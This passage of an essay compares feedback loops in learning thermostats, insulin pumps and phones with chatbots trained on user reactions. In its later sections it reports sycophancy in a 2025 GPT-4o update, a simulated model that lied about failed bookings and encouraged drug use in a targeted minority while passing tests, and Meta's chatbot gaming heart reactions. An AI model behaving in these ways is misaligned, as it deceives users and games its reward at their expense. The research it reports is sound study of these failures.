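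### ThermoCoach and suggestions that need approval

A designer can require a device to get the user's approval before it acts, instead of limiting what it does. ThermoCoach, a research system from the University of Virginia and the University of Michigan, emailed people suggested thermostat schedules and never changed the temperature itself. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues describe its 12-week field deployment in summer 2014, the main test of suggesting schedules instead of learning them automatically, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*

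The researchers installed a Nest thermostat in every home and divided the homes into three groups. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, and another used Nest's automation, Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. The ThermoCoach group also programmed it by hand, but received suggestions based on about six weeks of data from motion sensors and Bluetooth tags. Each household in this group got an email showing its current schedule beside three alternatives, with predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a note on comfort. The alternatives kept the household's usual temperatures but let the house get warmer when it was usually empty, and sometimes at night. People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first, or ignore the email.

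In *ThermoCoach*, Pisharoty (2014) compared 39 homes and found that those given suggested thermostat schedules saved 4.7% more energy than those programmed by hand and 12.4% more than those using Nest's automation. Compared with manual programming, energy costs were 5% lower with the suggested schedules and 7% higher with Nest. More than half of the cost gap between suggestions and automation therefore came from automation costing more than manual programming.

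Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a suggested schedule. Across all three groups, 15 homes had been keeping a single temperature all day. The six of these that received suggestions all changed their schedules, while none of the other nine did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a device can get people to change a setting they have never questioned by proposing a new one, which the Nest's Auto-Schedule cannot do.

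Approval also let people use information the sensors lacked. One woman kept rabbits and rejected a daytime temperature of 87 °F. Another refused to let the bedroom get warmer at night because she was having hot flashes. Two households accepted a schedule that turned out too warm, in one case for their fish, and corrected it themselves.

But a click is weak evidence that someone understands a schedule. One woman approved a suggestion without realizing that it included a setting of 83 °F. She turned the thermostat down whenever she saw 83 °F on it, but she didn't think to check the schedule until her last interview. She suggested that the system send a new proposal if someone keeps overriding the old one. In Energy Trust of Oregon's evaluation of Seasonal Savings, about a fifth of the people who had switched the feature on didn't know they had. Ignoring a suggestion doesn't necessarily mean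 rejecting it, either. Of the five ThermoCoach households that adopted nothing, two said they had been too busy, and one of these did not remember the email.

The deployment doesn't isolate the effect of asking permission. ThermoCoach designed its schedules to save energy, whereas Auto-Schedule mostly copied what people did, so the difference in schedules may explain the result. A cleaner test would apply ThermoCoach's schedules automatically in some homes and suggest the same schedules in others. The system also made only one round of suggestions, in one cooling season, so the deployment did not test for drift over repeated rounds. *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats* (Mather, 2015) reports that participants said they stayed comfortable and that the team was planning a study covering several seasons.

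### Showing and erasing what a device has learned

People can correct a learned setting more easily if they can see it. One of the two learning thermostats in the British study showed how each press changed the learned setting and the estimated monthly cost, and let the user save or undo the change. The other heated the house to the temperature the user asked for, then returned to the learned setting an hour later. Both had a page that showed the learned temperature for each price and listed the choices it was based on.

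Alan and colleagues found that people who saw the thermostat's learning directly tended to understand it better. An antiques dealer using the direct version correctly explained that it linked temperatures to prices. Two computer science PhD students using the less direct version thought it was learning the times of day when they changed the temperature. Someone who believed this might turn the heating down every night to teach the thermostat their bedtime, but the software would store the price instead. The direct version could be tiresome, though. It treated each press as one uncertain piece of evidence, so the dealer sometimes needed about four presses to move the setting by half a degree.

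Few people will study a page of learned settings unprompted. Yang and Newman found that Nest owners wanted to understand the thermostat mainly when something had gone wrong. They therefore suggest giving small explanations while people are doing something else, such as changing the temperature. A thermostat could show "learned from Monday and Tuesday" beside the current setting, so that somebody who had been ill on those days would notice the mistake.

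An undo button lets the user reverse one change without a full reset, which would also erase what the device had learned correctly. On the British thermostats, adjusting the learned temperatures by hand also erased the history they were based on, so the software asked for confirmation first.

Android phones have a small version of the same control. *Getting screen brightness right for every user* (Murdoch and Wright, 2018) explains that Android 9 learns how bright its owner likes the screen in different lighting. It trains on the owner's adjustments to the brightness slider and updates its model overnight while the phone charges. After a week, almost half of Google's test users were making fewer adjustments, and the total number had fallen by more than 10%. As with thermostats, this may be partly because users became more tolerant.

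A later option lets owners "Return adaptive brightness to the factory default settings", according to on-screen text quoted by 9to5Google. It is hard to find. On the Pixel 9, Android Authority says, owners have to open the storage settings of an app called Device Health Services and press "Clear storage" to reach the reset. The phone then has to learn their preferences again. A reset suits screen brightness well, because eyes adjust to a new brightness within minutes and relearning takes only a few movements of the slider. Someone who has spent a winter with the thermostat at 23 °C may take much longer to get used to 20 °C again.

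### Checking from outside the loop

A manufacturer can test whether its device causes drift by keeping a randomly chosen group of households on fixed settings. If the learned schedules get warmer over two winters and the fixed ones don't, the learning is the likely cause. Without such a group, the manufacturer cannot distinguish drift from changes people make for their own reasons, like those in the 28 Californian homes that gradually became cooler.

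The Seasonal Savings experiment in Oregon made such a comparison between a control group of 6,024 thermostats and a group of 9,144 that Nest considered inviting. The evaluators compared the whole groups, including people who had declined the feature, because people who accept an offer may differ from those who refuse. The difference between the groups was 0.52 °F. Roughly three-quarters of the second group had switched the feature on, so the evaluators divided the difference by that share to get the drop of 0.69 °F per participating thermostat.

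A simple before-and-after comparison of gas bills would have overstated the effect of Seasonal Savings. Among the homes with usable bills, winter gas use fell by 33 therms per home in the group considered for the feature, but it also fell by 8 therms in the control group. The evaluators thought the control group's reduction was probably due to recently installed Nests. Only the difference of 25 therms was evidence that the feature reduced gas use.

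Manufacturers sometimes assume a baseline instead of measuring one. Google Nest's *Nest thermostat Energy Savings* (2025) criticizes companies that calculate savings against a constant 72 °F and recommends well-designed studies of customers' actual energy use. Nest Labs' 2014 simulation also used a constant temperature as its baseline.

A control group shows the average effect of a device, and small random variations in its settings can show how strongly people respond to it. A thermostat could vary the evening temperature randomly between 19, 20 and 21 °C and record what the owner does. Each setting has to last long enough for her to get used to it, perhaps a week. If she turns the dial to 20 °C every time, she is not adapting, and a = 0. If she chooses 19.5, 20.5 and 21.5 °C, her choices move one for one with the setting, so a = 1, and her choices are almost no evidence of what she would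 want without the device.

Testing only one household would take too long. Suppose the thermostat varies the temperature by half a degree up or down, and her choices also vary by about 1 °C for unrelated reasons. Estimating *a* with a standard error of 0.05, which would distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 fairly reliably, would take about 1,600 week-long tests. One household would need 31 years to complete them, but a manufacturer could collect the same amount of data from 1,600 households in a week. The result would be an average, which could hide a minority of homes where the loop runs away.

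Random variations also cannot distinguish the owner who wants 25 °C from the one who wants 20 °C and keeps overshooting, because at any room temperature both would turn the dial to the same place. The thermostat could tell them apart by asking, an hour after a change, whether the room was too warm, too cold or about right. The owner who overshoots should say "too warm" more often, although half a degree is so little that she might need to answer many times before a pattern appeared.

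Questions take little effort to send, but people can ignore them and find frequent ones annoying. A manufacturer could ask each household only a few times a year and pool the answers. Even honest answers would describe what people find comfortable after living with the device, so the manufacturer would still need the control group to learn what the device had changed.

### Insulin pumps that learn

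Designers limit a device's learning when mistakes are dangerous, as in automated insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and its software adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too little insulin for years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can make someone unconscious within hours.

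Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump learns how much insulin its user needs. The user replaces the pump at least every three days, and each time the software updates its estimate from the total insulin delivered recently. The user selects the target glucose level from a fixed range, usually with a clinician's advice, and the software does not learn it. The software also pauses automatic delivery if the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL, regardless of what it has learned. If it has been delivering the maximum dose or none at all for too long, it sounds an alarm so the user can check what is wrong. A thermostat could similarly prompt its owner to review a setting that has reached its cap.

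This system has a feedback loop too, because the insulin total it learns from includes doses the software set. If the estimate is too high, the doses are too large and glucose falls. The sensor detects this, the software cuts the dose, and the next total is lower. This correction does not depend on the user complaining. A thermostat has no equivalent, because it can measure a room's temperature but not whether anyone likes it. However, the insulin system's protection depends on the sensor's accuracy, and sleeping on the sensor can cause a falsely low reading.

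The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these systems before companies can sell them. A device that adjusts a dose by a rule the FDA has reviewed is working as intended, but changing the rule modifies the device and may need a new review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some modifications in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA asks the company to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between groups of patients.

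Thermostat companies face no such review of how their products learn. Full regulatory approval would be excessive for a device whose mistakes usually just make a room too warm, but a manufacturer could cheaply adopt part of the FDA's approach. Before an update, it would state which settings the new rule may change, how far it may move them, and what result would make the company withdraw the rule.

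## What household devices show about objectives for more capable AI

A thermostat's manufacturer can list in advance what the device may change, because it affects its owner only by making a room warmer or cooler. A chatbot can flatter, argue, reassure or leave something out, and no list could cover every effect its replies might have. Chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text, and developers train these partly on how people react to earlier replies. The feedback loops in household devices therefore suggest an argument about more capable systems:

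1. A system's objective scores it by a proxy drawn from people's behaviour.
2. The system affects that behaviour.
3. A good score therefore cannot show, on its own, that the system is serving those people.
4. More capable systems have more ways to affect behaviour.
5. So the fault matters more as systems become more capable.

Premise 1 fits a feed that maximises viewing time, but is only partly true of chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals (scores that training tries to raise) used for ChatGPT. Some reflect whether users like the answers, and others whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe. How strong the argument is depends on how much weight training gives to users' reactions.

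The evidence for premise 2 is mixed even in homes. Switching off autoplay cut Netflix viewing by 21 minutes a day, but a false sleep score did not measurably change anyone's sleep.

Step 3 follows only if the system can raise its score without serving people better. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. A thumbs-up then doubles the odds that an answer was good. If the chatbot learns to make its bad answers flattering enough to earn a thumbs-up 76% of the time, its ratings go up, but a thumbs-up now raises those odds by only about 5%.

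Premise 4 alone does not establish step 5. A more capable system may also be better at working out what people want, and its developers may get better at checking it. The fault grows with capability only if the system's influence increases faster than both abilities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI said that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

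Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

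OpenAI then tested the update partly with the same kind of evidence, giving candidate versions to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits. Users preferred one version's replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees with colleagues at The New York Times. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that this version felt off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

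This is a clear case of the fault in step 3. Users' approval had helped train the model, so their approval in the trial was a poor independent check on it. But users also helped correct the mistake. The most vocal complained at once, and their complaints about the chatbot's overall manner were better evidence than thousands of ratings of single replies.

User ratings changed the model, but nobody has shown the rest of a feedback loop, in which the flattering model changed what users rated highly and OpenAI then trained on those new ratings. The company withdrew the update within days.

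Withdrawing the update also solved only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from March to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted that version among the overly sycophantic ones. A rollback, like a thermostat reset, works only if the earlier setting was good. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The cases were not limited to the April update, and they do not establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

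In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help reduce flattery that users soon tire of, much as optimizing a recommender over a longer period helps reduce clickbait. But optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

### Experiments on training with users' reactions

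Researchers had produced more extreme behaviour in simulations the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the team repeatedly retrained it on those ratings. They used about 128,000 opening situations, in which users talked about personal problems, tried to book tickets, considered harmful acts, or brought up politics.

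Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the tool failed, and simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. So the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

Williams and colleagues then had most users with personal problems reward sound advice, while as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise that minority from their descriptions and encouraged them, for example, to use drugs, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

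This result supports premise 4. The Nest's Auto-Schedule applies the same rule to every household, whereas a language model can please each person in a different way, so its average scores can look normal while it gives a few people terrible advice.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking test, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking in subtler ways.

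All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they do not show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit.

A loop can also form without retraining. Alexander Pan and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), studied models that respond to the results of their own outputs. In one experiment, a model wrote social media posts to attract engagement and could draw on its previous posts when writing new ones. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

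Meta tested training its chatbot on real users' reactions, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction different weights alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

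| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot's replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as its other replies to get one. So it learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

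The reward model accurately predicted the hearts that users gave, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but hearts were the wrong thing to predict.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase was modest, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from a model trained on annotators' judgements. Still, the experiment involved real users of a real product, and it shows how a company can raise users' approval while making its chatbot worse by the company's own measure.

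### Whether chatbots change their users

Hearts and ratings do not show whether a chatbot has a lasting effect on people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested for lasting effects in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Three groups discussed a personal matter with a chatbot every other day. The chatbot affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

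People with the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. They also felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it stored no memory of earlier conversations. The software stayed the same, so the change must have been in the users or in what they chose to discuss.

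In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. The main reasons they gave were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that chose a chatbot by user preference would therefore have picked the version that left people slightly less satisfied with their friends and family. The difference in satisfaction was small and the result exploratory, so it needs repeating.

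The best trial so far found little sign that memory strengthens such effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but memory did not speed this up or make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final test.

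Over five days, people who used the version with memory or the one that knew nothing about them became less comfortable asking other humans for advice. Those whose chatbot had the survey summary showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the daily changes may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. It was also too short to rule out slow drift.

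Premise 2 therefore holds for chatbots, but the measured effects are much smaller than the dramatic cases in the news suggest. Those cases may involve a vulnerable minority, and the average effect can be small even if a few people are strongly affected.

### Current models and what they remember

People reward flattery less reliably than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people compared pairs of replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

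The preference for agreeable replies depended heavily on who was judging. When users made unsound moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project collecting diverse values from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore get a better proxy by choosing its judges and instructions more carefully.

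Replacing human judges with software does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness. Its rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model they trained on 20 such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to show the effect, so these figures do not indicate how common the effect is.

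Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, also linked memory profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT 5.1.

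Some assistants now write their own notes about a user and read them in later conversations. These notes are the closest equivalent to a learned thermostat schedule, because a single remark can shape what the assistant does for months. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two such assistants. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a dubious claim in one chat. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

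In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and that people should catalogue everything they own. The assistant noted this as the user's preferred method. In the next chat, the user asked for a guide to help clients clear cluttered rooms, and the assistant told the clients to catalogue every item.

The assistants relied on the dubious claim in their later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it, compared with 35.6% where they had not. The assistants chose what to save, so some of this gap could come from claims that were more persuasive to begin with. But the gap was still 28.4 points in comparisons between runs of the same task.

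Newer models failed much less often, but a larger share of their remaining failures came from memory. In one of the two assistants, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with its successor, GPT-6-Sol. Across four model families, the newest generation failed 16.8% of the time when it had saved nothing and 40.8% when it had saved the claim.

These results count against the simplest version of step 5, in which the fault must get worse as models improve. They do not show that greater capability alone reduces the fault, because developers have also been working to reduce sycophancy since 2025. Such work can overshoot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gives "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising.

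### Language models that run the home

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home bring language models to the devices where these feedback loops began. These assistants could prevent one of the oldest misreadings, in which a device treats a temporary change as a lasting preference. The Californian with the visiting daughter could have told an assistant that the cooler setting was only for her stay, and if he had forgotten, the assistant could have asked.

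A strong objection to the whole argument is that household devices rely on proxies because they cannot understand what their owners say, while language models largely can. A system that can ask people what they want has less need to infer it from their behaviour.

But a system that understands a request may still not fulfill it. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the user plainly asked for a ticket. The model lied because its training rewarded good ratings, and lying earned better ratings than telling the truth.

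People's stated wishes can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, personal commitments and broader values. A woman might tell her assistant in October to keep the heating bill down, then demand a warmer room every evening in January. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that over ten rounds of a user's objections, models moved towards the user's immediate preference and away from the long-term goal. The same shift in the woman's assistant would be a failure if she still cared most about the bill, but the right response if she had changed her mind.

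Asking her would help, though the wording matters. Kanwal and Tran cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Similarly, "Shall I keep it at 73 °F?" may get a different answer from "What temperature would you like?", especially from someone who has got used to 73 °F.

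Saved notes could introduce new misreadings. In tests by Mao and colleagues, 38.8% of runs had the assistant recording the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, and 25% had it leaving out who made the claim. In a home, an assistant could record "keep it cool while she's here" as "the family prefers a cool house". Omitting the speaker is even worse when members of the household disagree about the heating.

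Mao and colleagues did not test Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, so these figures show what can happen to a saved remark but not how often it happens in homes. With one model, taking a claim back in conversation reduced later failures from 36.3% to 33.6%, while telling the assistant to correct or delete its note reduced them to 30.3%. A firm instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the note. A household assistant should therefore let people see its notes, as the British thermostats did with their learned temperatures, and mark which ones are temporary.

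### How far the comparison with a thermostat goes

Evidence from thermostats can be relevant to systems that plan and model their users' minds, even though thermostats do neither. Premise 2 requires only an effect on behaviour, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that GPT-4o planned to make people dependent on praise. If a feedback loop can mislead designers even when a system has no plan, a system that can plan has a further way to exploit the same weakness. Household devices cannot show, however, how likely a capable system is to manipulate people deliberately.

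Others would blame companies rather than learning. The account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries provides good evidence for this view. By April 2025, OpenAI was treating the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure, and it released the flattering update despite its own staff's doubts. In August it introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

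People made those decisions, and a different metric could have prevented much of the trouble. But commercial motives do not explain why Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye, because cutting conversations short is bad for a business that wants people to keep talking. The company chose the proxy, but training produced a way of satisfying it that nobody there chose or wanted. A charity or a government would also need some measure of whether its chatbot was working, and could run into the same problem.

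The difference in stakes is a harder objection to answer. Household loops are slow, inexpensive and mostly reversible. A thermostat that drifts by two degrees wastes some gas, and its owner can turn it down when the bill arrives. People live comfortably with such devices, but this offers little reassurance about systems that advise millions of people or act on their behalf. The devices' failures are also weak evidence that more capable systems will cause disaster, since designers usually take more care when mistakes are dangerous.

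That care works only if somebody can detect the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap" in their model of people with personal AI assistants. They set the probability that someone relies on the assistant at

e^(−γ·d²),

where *d* is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ determines how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. If the person and the assistant are both out of date in the same way, *d* is zero and the person relies on the assistant completely, even though its advice no longer suits their circumstances. The formula is an assumption, and real people also notice when advice turns out badly. But they may notice late, or blame something else.

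Insulin pumps show that a learning system can be reasonably safe when the stakes are high. The pump's software can correct a mistaken dose because a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, regardless of what the user thinks of the treatment. Developers can often check a chatbot's answers to mathematics or programming questions in a similar way, by testing them. But the results of its advice about a marriage or a career may take years to appear, and the user's approval may be the only measurement anyone makes in the meantime.
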